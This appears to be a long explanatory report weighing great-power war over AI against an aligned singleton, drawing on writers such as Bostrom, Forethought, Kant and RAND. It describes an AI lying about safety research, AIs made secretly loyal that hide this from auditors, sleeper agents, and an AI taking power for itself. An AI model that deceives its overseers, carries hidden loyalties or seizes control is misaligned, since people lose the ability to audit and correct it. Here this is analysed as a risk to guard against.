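# Great-power war over AI or an aligned singleton? Comparing the long-run outcomes

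## What is being compared, and who has argued for each side?

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build AI systems that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, and some writers expect the first country to succeed to gain lasting power over the rest. People who study the long-term future have mostly worried that such an AI would escape human control. A smaller body of writing is about an AI that faithfully serves one government or group, which uses it to permanently impose its values on the world. A few people have suggested that even a war between great powers might lead to a better future than this, since it would wreck the supply of advanced chips and end the leader's advantage. Others answer that war would make extinction, loss of control over AI and tyranny all more likely.

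### The terms

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. It may contain many different people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and Bostrom says it could be good, bad or neutral.

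He also thought that surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton permanently stable. Later writers use the more general term "value lock-in" for an event after which the values held by powerful actors are very unlikely to leave a narrow range. If a ruler could never die, lose an election or face a successful revolt, that ruler's values would keep shaping the world.

Here, an AI is aligned when it does what its human principals (the people it works for) intend, and an aligned singleton is a singleton whose AI is aligned. The principals can be anyone, with good or bad values, so a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI has an aligned one. Some writers instead use "aligned" for an AI that serves humanity as a whole, and readers who understand "aligned singleton" that way will find the case for war hard to understand.

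The usual route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more precisely, requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. That standard is very hard to meet. Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted there. Neither the United States nor China has such a lead today. In 2026 the Institute for Security Studies' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* put the American lead over China at about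 seven months and called this essentially parity, though seven months might matter a great deal if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly.

If nobody gains a decisive advantage, the outcome is multipolar, meaning that several independent powers remain and none can dominate the others. Great-power war means direct armed conflict between the strongest states, here chiefly the United States and China. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would not count if the United States stayed out of it. Much of the writing on war and AI still concerns Taiwan, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, which provide most of the compute, or processing power, that AI depends on. People who see something hopeful in a war usually have in mind a strategic reset, in which existing leads in AI vanish and it is again undecided who will shape the future.

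### Three comparisons that run together

This report compares a great-power war over AI with an aligned singleton. The supposed benefit of war is political, because it would stop one group from deciding everything. War would not save anyone from an out-of-control AI, since the AI in this case does what its makers want.

Far more has been written comparing war with a race that may end in misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. AI 2027, a widely read forecast in the form of a story, centres on this danger. An American company discovers that its AI has been lying about safety research, with China only a few months behind, and must choose between racing on and falling back on a less capable model. Given that danger, a war looks like a way to buy time. One forum commenter argued, as a challenge, that people who judge acts only by results, and who are sure that AI is coming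 fast, that safety research will fail and that everyone will then die, should prefer even a nuclear war that leaves survivors. The reply was that such a war would only postpone the problem, and would probably leave civilisation in a worse state to solve it. The LessWrong user scott loop thought a world war over AI was more likely to cause mass death than AI itself, but granted that AI's worst case is worse because nobody would be left.

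War can also be compared with a negotiated peace. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, from July 2026, presents a plan that depends on a joint American and Chinese regime for regulating AI. Even if a war would be better than permanent tyranny, it may be much worse than a treaty, an option that is left out when only war and the singleton are compared.

These other comparisons are hard to keep out because nobody can tell beforehand whether a leading country's AI will end up aligned, misaligned or under some international agreement. Anyone judging a war in advance has to compare it with a mixture of all these futures, and can easily apply an argument that holds for one of them to another. Delay is the clearest example. If the AI would otherwise kill everyone, a few more years for safety research could be worth a great deal, but if it would have been aligned anyway, those years help only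 if they change who ends up in charge or what that group wants, which has to be argued separately.

### Who has spoken for war, and how far they went

No one seems to have published a sustained defence of the claim that great-power war would be better than an aligned singleton, though one could easily go unnoticed in a literature scattered across forums and newsletters. The case has to be assembled from forum comments, arguments for delaying AI and older theories of war, and most of their writers were arguing for something else.

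The forum comments are short and hesitant. One commenter leaned towards thinking that a Chinese attack that destroyed TSMC would be good on balance, because it would slow Chinese AI, which the commenter expected to put the most powerful systems in Xi Jinping's hands. This is close to the comparison in this report, but with a specific singleton in mind. The commenter also said that the human and economic toll would be enormous, and that wars have a poor record of solving problems without great damage.

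The closest thing to a detailed reset scenario is a work of fiction, *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, posted in April 2025 as an alternative to AI 2027. In it, China invades Taiwan, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Replacement plants will take more than four years to build, AI progress slows drastically, and the story ends with "cautious optimism" that two world leaders might agree to limit new chip production. But its author says that the title is partly a joke and that the events are in many ways "quite horrific". The story also doesn't depict a great-power war, because the Americans stay out of the fighting, and its good outcomes come from the chip shortage and the hope of a treaty.

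*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a 2026 post, imagines a world war in which a conflict over Taiwan joins those over Ukraine and Iran, but it makes no recommendations. The author wonders whether China might have the leading AI industry by 2030, which would change who leads but hardly be a reset. One commenter expected the war to delay dangerous AI in both countries. Another warned that if the two sides ended up with similar amounts of compute, neither would have a lead that gave it time to fix a misaligned system.

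Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, fears a singleton but does not endorse war. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2024), he contrasted a one-world state, which he calls the Antichrist, with Armageddon, his word for nuclear war and other technological disasters. He objects that a world state's power would be unchecked and its subjects would have nowhere to escape to. He said people should be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". This is a claim about which danger gets too little attention, and it does not imply that the world state would be worse. Thiel also said that nobody wants a nuclear war with China, and he prefers the religious wording because it makes both options sound bad and so pushes people to look for a third. Fortune (2026) reported that he has since published the argument in the journal First Things.

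In June 2023 the Russian foreign-policy scholar Sergei Karaganov made the boldest published case for risking war to break up a dominant power. He argued in Russia in Global Affairs that Russia should lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons, move quickly through a series of threats and, if the West still did not back down, strike targets in several countries. The reward would be the end of Western hegemony and a future he describes as bright and multipolar. AI appears in the article only as something that makes accidental escalation likelier. Karaganov hopes the threats will suffice, and he believes the right strategy can cut the risk of retaliation to an absolute minimum. His case depends heavily on that belief, since people killed in a nuclear war would not benefit from a multipolar future. The Carnegie Endowment published a reply (2023) objecting that he never properly explained why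 a nuclear outcome would be desirable for Russia.

Cold War writers debated a similar choice, with world communism in place of the singleton. Christianity Today, quoting Time magazine from February 1958, attributed to Bertrand Russell and Philip Toynbee the view that communist domination, the probable result of nuclear disarmament, was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. In *The Cold War and the West*, the American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) attacked people who treated nuclear war as the greatest of all evils. He argued that their view implied nothing could be worth fighting for, however free the West became. But he wanted readiness to fight because he was convinced it would prevent the war. He also called it "patently absurd" to suppose that war and surrender were the only alternatives, since the balance of terror was then preventing both.

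The oldest version is Immanuel Kant's. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, quotes him as holding that separate states in a condition of war are "nevertheless better" than one power that has swallowed the rest, because a universal monarchy ends in "soulless despotism" and then in anarchy. Kant even called war an "indispensable means" of advancing culture at humanity's present stage. As Fang reconstructs the reasoning, a ruler with rivals has to leave subjects enough freedom for trade and industry to flourish, and that freedom lets them educate themselves politically and push for reform. A world ruler has no such incentive. Other scholars, including Pauline Kleingeld, think Kant objected only to creating a world state by force. Kant's remarks support the case for war less than they first seem to, because by "condition of war" he means the standing possibility of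 war among independent states, and he hoped a federation would keep war from breaking out. His argument favours a world with several powers, which can exist without a war to bring it about.

### Who has spoken on the other side

Few people defend an aligned singleton under that name either. The closest are those who want the United States or a group of democracies to win the AI race. Mateusz cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead and then share the benefits with countries that support it. Mateusz says such proposals assume, usually without argument, that American dominance would be good, other things being equal. Bostrom makes a more general case that a singleton could prevent arms races and other contests that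 independent states may be unable to stop. But if it went bad, no other society would be left to overtake it, take in its refugees or set an example.

Opponents of war have been more specific. *Formosa*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts that an invasion of Taiwan would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. This figure is one person's judgement. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (2025) argues, contrary to the reset argument, that an invasion could erase the American lead and with it the time that a careful leader would need to slow down and make its AI safe. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that a war would almost certainly slow AI, but its author expects secret national projects and little room for safety research if leaders came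 to see the importance of AI during the fighting.

Mateusz, following Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's report *The Manhattan Trap*, lists great-power war, concentration of power and loss of control as dangers of the same AI race. On this view, the race creates the choice between war and a singleton, and the sensible response is to stay out of the race.

### A better outcome is not yet a reason to act

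Showing that war might turn out better is not enough to show that anyone should seek it. A historian may believe that the Black Death raised the wages of the peasants who survived it without thinking that anyone should have spread the plague. A government that sought war would be killing people for certain in exchange for a speculative benefit, and it could not choose which of the many possible wars it got. It would also have to show that no treaty or slower method could achieve the same benefit. Among the writers above, only Karaganov comes close to arguing that war should be sought, and his reasons are unconnected with AI.

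Even the claim about outcomes depends on four quantities. The first is the value of the singleton that the war would prevent. The second is how much the war adds to the risk of extinction or another permanent loss. The third is the chance that the war produces a singleton anyway, perhaps under the victor, or perhaps because frightened survivors demand one; Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. The fourth is the value of the world that follows if no singleton emerges, and that world need not be free or peaceful.

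A war could carry a large risk of extinction and still be better in the long run if the singleton would be worth almost nothing. But if the singleton would be nearly as good as the likely alternative, even a small added risk of extinction would make war the worse choice, before counting the people killed in the war itself.

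## How good would a world run by an aligned singleton be?

How good an aligned singleton would be depends mostly on who its principals are and whether anyone could correct them later, though almost any singleton would bring a few benefits.

### What a single authority could do

Arms races come first on Bostrom's list of problems that a singleton could solve. Two states may both prefer disarmament, yet each keeps building weapons because it cannot trust the other to stop. The race is expensive even if no war follows, and with future weapons it could end in extinction. A singleton would have no rival to race against, and this advantage grows with time because a world of rival powers has to survive the danger every year. If the yearly chance of a war that ended civilisation were one in a thousand, to take an invented figure, the chance of avoiding such a war for a thousand years would be about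 37%.

Settling space raises a similar problem. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson that predicts rival colonists would burn up the resources of space in a race to claim them. Also, if groups that spend nothing on art, leisure or kindness multiply fastest under competition, they may eventually make up most of the population, though nobody wanted that. A singleton could change which traits are an advantage, for example by guaranteeing resources to groups that don't expand.

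The remaining item on Bostrom's list is the danger that a state or small elite might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to take most of the world's resources. He grants that this might create a singleton, and says that one formed beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. The winner of an AI race would come to power in the way he hoped an earlier singleton would prevent. It would still end arms races, but he argues for a singleton "of a good type", and winning a race is not evidence that the winner is one.

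### Aligned to whom?

A perfectly obedient AI carries out cruel orders as readily as kind ones. Some people think the ruler's starting values may not matter much, because anyone with unlimited intelligent advice would eventually work out what is good and do it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts held this view. If they are right, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of turning out very well.

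There are two reasons to think a world run by an aligned singleton could be good. Much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which AI could help correct. Wealth might also help, because a ruler with whole galaxies to spend would soon run out of personal comforts to buy, so even one with only a faint wish to do good could end up spending most of that wealth on it.

The essay is sceptical of both points. Politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. A ruler could use AI in the same way. Not all selfish wants run out, either, since someone might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to their own image. The world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. The essay treats this as weak evidence,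 which seems right because nobody has ever been rich enough to test the claim properly.

If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same conclusions. Even two people who both came to accept classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness minus suffering, could disagree about which experiences are the happiest and what kinds of mind produce them with the fewest resources. That disagreement hardly matters with today's technology, because both would start by curing the same diseases, but it would matter a great deal if they were deciding what to build out of a galaxy.

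These arguments suggest that a lone ruler is unlikely to aim at the best possible future, but they don't show that the result would be bad. A vain ruler who spent 99.9% of the world's resources on monuments might still leave everyone else far richer than people are now. Whether that counts as a good outcome or a nearly total loss depends on how much better than this the best futures are.

### Moral error with no outside critic

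Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that the best futures are far better than most pleasant ones. They give extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A near-best future, or eutopia, scores above 0.9 and a "mostly-great" future above 0.5. The values are based on gambles, so a future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

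They then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, with war gone and nature restored. Even this world might contain a terrible mistake that its inhabitants didn't notice. They might own digital minds that deserve rights. Or they might give digital minds the vote, and those minds might multiply until they controlled society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. People might pursue blissful experiences when knowledge and friendship matter more, or the reverse. Such unnoticed mistakes are plausible because most people since the rise of farming have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and often did not see that these were wrong.

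A toy model shows how a single flaw could do so much damage. Suppose that the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, but the expected value of their product is only about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. This result comes mainly from multiplying the factors. If they were averaged instead, a typical future would score about 0.5, so anyone who thinks that great happiness can make up for a lack of diversity has reason to reject the model.

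Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that a great future is hard to reach on almost every reasonable moral view. On views where value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a perfect society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Views that put a ceiling on value can make a great future easier to reach. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is again nearly proportional to resources. And if good and bad things count separately, each with its own ceiling, even a tiny proportion of bad things keeps the total far below what was possible. They find only one narrow family of views on which a great future is easy to reach, and they consider those views implausible.

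The reasoning is careful, but its conclusion is hard to believe. On this view, people should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to being guaranteed any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Plenty of people would refuse that gamble and conclude that the theory is wrong somewhere.

Even if the target is narrow, that lowers the expected value of every future, including those with many powers, so it is not yet an argument against a singleton. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be. A singleton worth 5% would hardly be worse than average. The objection has to be that a singleton is worse at finding and correcting its mistakes, because it has no neighbours whose success could reveal them. Bostrom answers that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its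 borders. That could work, but only as long as the rulers tolerate societies that prove them wrong.

Outside critics have limits too. Past reforms owed a lot to victims who protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do any of this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. Even in a world of many states, every state might make the same mistake about them.

### How a few people could take control

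Dictators have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy.

One way is to build AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. During a crisis with a rival power, a head of state might press for military robots that obey the commander-in-chief. The developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and some robots might then obey an illegal order. A president could also fill the civil service with AI that puts presidential instructions first, and strikes or mass resignations would then achieve little.

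An AI's loyalty can also be hidden. A chief executive who has replaced most of a company's staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to them. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, until secretly loyal systems are running the army's robots. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they have a chance to act on them. An outside auditor might miss the hidden loyalty, especially if the company has much better AI than the auditor.

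In the third way, a few people might keep the best AI systems to themselves and have millions of copies work on weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They could build their own force in secret or seize control of an existing one, even if the army had no AI beforehand. The force need not be large, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

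The report's proposed safeguards include training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing models for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several independent suppliers. It also recommends that no single person command enough military AI to take over. Forethought believes that early work on such measures could make the risk very low, though it concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a national AI project prepare response plans for internal power grabs, as well as for the theft of its models and threats of military action.

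Nobody has tried these safeguards against people with superhuman advisers. Several also need more than one centre of power, because they rely on suppliers and auditors who are independent of those in power. A singleton would have to choose to preserve that independence. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. It also expects war, or the threat of war, to weaken scrutiny and rush military AI into use.

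A coup could also fail to produce an aligned singleton. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily use other humans to control it. An AI with hidden aims would then be well placed to take power for itself.

If a cruel ruler did secure a world state, the regime might never end. In a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes softened for two main reasons. Less committed successors replaced their founders, as happened after Stalin and Mao died, and freer, richer countries abroad made the official ideology hard to believe. A world state would have no such countries outside it, and AI might solve the problem of succession.

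A defender of singletons can answer that rulers without foreign enemies have less to fear and so less reason to terrorize their subjects. But rulers have also treated their subjects better because they feared losing to rivals, as Kant thought, and because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. An AI workforce would remove that need. A ruler who had nothing to fear and needed nobody might be kind, indifferent or sadistic, and a sadistic one with enough resources could create a world worse than extinction. An aligned singleton could therefore have negative value, which is easy to forget when comparing it only with extinction.

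### A committee in charge

The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* describes fairly concretely how a singleton could form. The follow-up scenario in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts how the leading company, OpenBrain, shuts down its misaligned model and builds safer successors. A small committee of government officials and company leaders ends up directing an aligned superintelligence. Much of what follows is very good, including peace with China, cures for many diseases and the end of poverty.

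The scenario's writers say they are predicting, not recommending, and that they hope what they depict does not happen. They add that this ending was the harder one to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the same team's later work in 2026, summarize the two endings as human extinction and an "irreversible concentration of power".

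By ordinary standards, the committee's world is far better than the present one, but its people owe this to the restraint of a handful of officials and executives whom nobody elected to govern the world. A committee is safer than a single ruler because its members can watch one another, and each has a reason to insist on audits and oppose hidden loyalties. But the members could also agree to keep everyone else out of power. If the majority made a moral mistake, only the outvoted members would have the power to stop it.

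Small groups are also unlikely to include people with rare but correct moral views. Suppose one person in a hundred would, after enough thought, recognise the best values and act on them. A committee of ten random people would have slightly less than a 10% chance of including one, while humanity as a whole would include about 80 million. Real committees are not chosen at random. Their members may be wiser than average, or merely hungrier for power, which seems at least as likely.

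A better singleton would delay irreversible decisions, such as how to divide up space, and would give many groups a real say in them. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls a society a "viatopia" if it can guide itself towards a near-best future without knowing what that future looks like. He thinks it would plausibly have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many futures still open and a reflective way of making major decisions. A democratic world republic could meet this description and still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and so might a committee that gave up most of its power after the emergency.

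No outside body can hold a singleton to its promises, so it has to be restrained from within, perhaps by an AI that refuses orders that break the constitution. Such an AI is aligned with the rules its principals once agreed to, so it will sometimes defy what they want now. If nobody can amend those rules, the founders' mistakes become permanent, but a small group may capture the amendment process if it is too easy. Human constitutions have the same problem, but people who live under a bad one can hope for a revolution or help from abroad.

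### Trading between different values

People who disagree about what matters can sometimes all get most of what they want. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) gives the example of Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals. Paul becomes a vegetarian in return for Victoria giving money to fight poverty, and both think the world is better as a result.

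Forethought's essay applies this to the far future and considers it the most likely way to get a mostly great one if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. Suppose most people want something like the common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also create things that several of them value, such as beings who are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent negotiators and unbreakable contracts might allow bargains that are impossible today.

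Trade works less well when both sides want as many resources as possible for very specific purposes. Two groups who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Threats are a greater danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. Even if such people carried out only a small proportion of their threats, the suffering could outweigh much of the good from trade.

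Trade needs many people with different values and their own resources, so a dictator or small committee would prevent most of it. But someone also has to enforce contracts and prevent threats, and a single authority might do that better than many rival powers. Trade may go best under a singleton that keeps order and leaves nearly all wealth and decisions to others. It is much less clear that an AI race would produce such a singleton.

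### Would several powers do better?

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single dominant AI would then have a 90% chance of not sharing them. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would share them, and humans might survive by joining coalitions, as small states do.

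Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are concerned with AI that pursues its own goals. Their argument can be adapted to human rulers of whom one in ten is good, but it then becomes less decisive. If value grows in proportion to the resources that good rulers control, a guaranteed tenth of the world under good rulers is worth the same on average as a 10% chance of a good ruler controlling all of it. A world divided among several powers is better than a singleton if the good minority can gain more than its share through trade, or if a modest amount of resources is enough for most of what matters. It is worse if the powers fight, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that persistent conflict could reverse their conclusion.

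They also model which outcome is likelier. The second AI starts some time after the first, a delay they call the lag. The first needs a certain time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the second needs a certain time to prepare a defence. Both take equally long to develop, so that period cancels out, and a single winner emerges whenever

attack time < lag + defence time.

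In one example, the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, and a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, the chance of a single winner drops to about 0.3%. The paper makes a provisional case for expecting a single winner, partly because attackers have the advantage in cyberwarfare when both sides spend little. Heavier spending may shift the advantage to defenders.

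There are also reasons to expect several powers to last. A leader gains little from self-improving AI if each improvement takes months to train and the next competitor is only a few months behind. Progress may also slow as the easy improvements run out, and chips and power stations take time to build however capable the AI is. A leader able to defeat any one of the weaker powers may still lose to an alliance of them. The AI Futures Project judged at the start of 2026 that several American companies were competing for the lead, and its follow-up scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. But close rivals within one country could still end up under a single government, so competition between companies is weaker evidence for a multipolar world than competition between states.

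A lasting balance of power would bring back the problems that Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve. Each power would have to spend on weapons and growth or risk falling behind, and AIs that spent resources on human welfare might be outcompeted by those that did not. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a related danger. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can gradually stop serving human interests, even without a coup or rebellion and even if each AI does what its owner asks. A company that kept humans in charge would make decisions more slowly and lose business, and a state that did so would fear losing a war.

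A singleton could slow or stop this drift because it would have no competitors. But its rulers would have to want to do so, and once machines did all the work, those rulers would no longer need the people whose influence they were protecting.

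## How could rivalry over AI lead to war between great powers?

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that fight could nearly always have done better by agreeing beforehand to something like the war's outcome. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that they sometimes fail to agree partly because of the commitment problem. A deal may depend on one side keeping a promise later, when it will be strong enough to break it. A state that expects its rival to be first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, faces a severe form of this problem.

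### Why a shift in power can cause a war

Suppose a leading state and a challenger are competing for benefits worth 100 in total, 10 this year and 90 over all later years. A war now would decide who gets all 100. Each side has an even chance of winning and would lose 10 in the fighting, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from war. An even split would give each side 50, so both prefer it to war.

Now suppose the leader will have superintelligence next year, and the challenger's chance of winning a later war will drop to 5%. By fighting then, the challenger would gain an average of 4.5 (5% of 90) and lose 10, so it would give in and the leader could keep everything. The most the leader can hand over beforehand is this year's 10. It would willingly promise more, because war leaves it with 40 and an even split would leave it with 50, but nobody could force it to keep that promise once it was so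 strong. The challenger therefore attacks, because it expects 40 from war now and at most 10 from peace.

Peace is possible if war is more destructive. If each side would lose 45 by fighting, as it might in a nuclear war, attacking would be worth only 5 and the challenger would accept the 10 instead. Doubt about whether the technology will shift power also makes war less likely. Suppose each side would again lose only 10 in a war, and that without superintelligence the two would go on splitting the later years evenly. If the leader gave up all of this year's 10, the challenger would attack only if it put the chance of the power shift above one in three.

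The example also sets the value of being dominated at zero, but a government might consider it far worse. If the challenger valued being dominated at −100, it would accept any war that did it less than 90 units of harm.

### A rival about to reach superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. For the sake of argument, they accept the view of AI race advocates that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. China is fairly safe today because it could destroy American cities even in a war it was losing. A superintelligence able to disable China's nuclear weapons would end that protection, so China would have to act before the United States finished building one. It might risk a limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping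 that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might hide its progress, though it is hard to conceal so much electricity and so many chips and researchers. Or China might expect to win, which requires a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. If China can steal the American models, it has less reason to attack, but the United States then loses the lead it was racing for.

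Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could bind itself in advance by building its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any later AI without the same rule. This would address the commitment problem directly, but the United States may be reluctant to accept such a tight constraint, and China would need some way to check that the AI actually had the rule.

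Katzke and Futerman think that both countries would still prefer mutual restraint. In their model, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their argument requires this order.) On these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the military, models the race in this second way and finds that the incentives favour speed until governments create a way to coordinate. Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a low value because it risks war, an uncontrollable AI and the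 end of democracy at home. A government that was confident its AI would be aligned, and untroubled by the concentration of power, would set the value much higher.

### Would a government really attack?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But they give several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Officials with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to picture either rival going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. China also doesn't obviously behave as though it were racing to superintelligence.

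Their doubts are weaker for a later stage of the race. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues think a government might do the same if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. Officials' reassuring scepticism could disappear within months, and warnings meant to make them take AI safety seriously might contribute to that.

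The advantage might also be smaller than feared. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, a contributor to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a preventive war would be a mistake. But a government that wrongly believed its missiles were vulnerable might still be quick to fire them in a crisis.

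In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or beats people across a broad range of tasks. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This reverses the usual picture, in which a state attacks out of desperation because it is behind. It makes some sense, because a state that already has AGI knows its value and may have new weapons to use, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast. A war to preserve a monopoly on AGI would be an attempt to create a singleton.

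The newsletter Import AI concluded from a retitled version of the paper that telling leaders how much AI may change the world could itself be dangerous, because war becomes more likely if they believe in powerful AI. Keeping them ignorant hardly seems better, since they might then learn the truth during a crisis.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

A government might threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project in the hope of never having to do it. This is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would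 sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert interference in the training of a model and going as far as strikes on data centres. The paper argues that the AI powers are already in this position and that governments should make it more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities.

The theory is that China would rather risk war than be dominated and the United States would rather slow down than fight China, so the two would settle on slower development under mutual threat. This would solve the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power. But the threat has to be believable, and critics doubt that it would be.

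In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare mutual sabotage with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a country could pass the danger point without any single step that seemed worth a war. A missile's owner is usually obvious, while an attack carried out by AI might imitate another country's methods. Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly devastate its target, but a company could rebuild a bombed data centre or move its work underground. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim of sabotage could threaten to retaliate. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was less frightening than carrying out their threat of sabotage.

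The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made some of these objections earlier, in their reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient to attack. Their proposal draws on Cold War measures that made nuclear forces harder to destroy and so gave each side less reason to strike first. But it conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Protected data centres are poor targets for a panicked rival, but the protection also makes it easier for their owner to race ahead, and the rival may want to strike before it is complete.

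Rivals may also struggle to see each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether they can track it well enough by watching chips, computing power and data centres. A commenter defending the strategy under Wildeford and Delaney's article proposes a fairly clear line, which is thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human help. The commenter says this would take months and that rivals could see and disrupt it. That may be true of large data centres, but satellite images would not show an improvement in algorithms.

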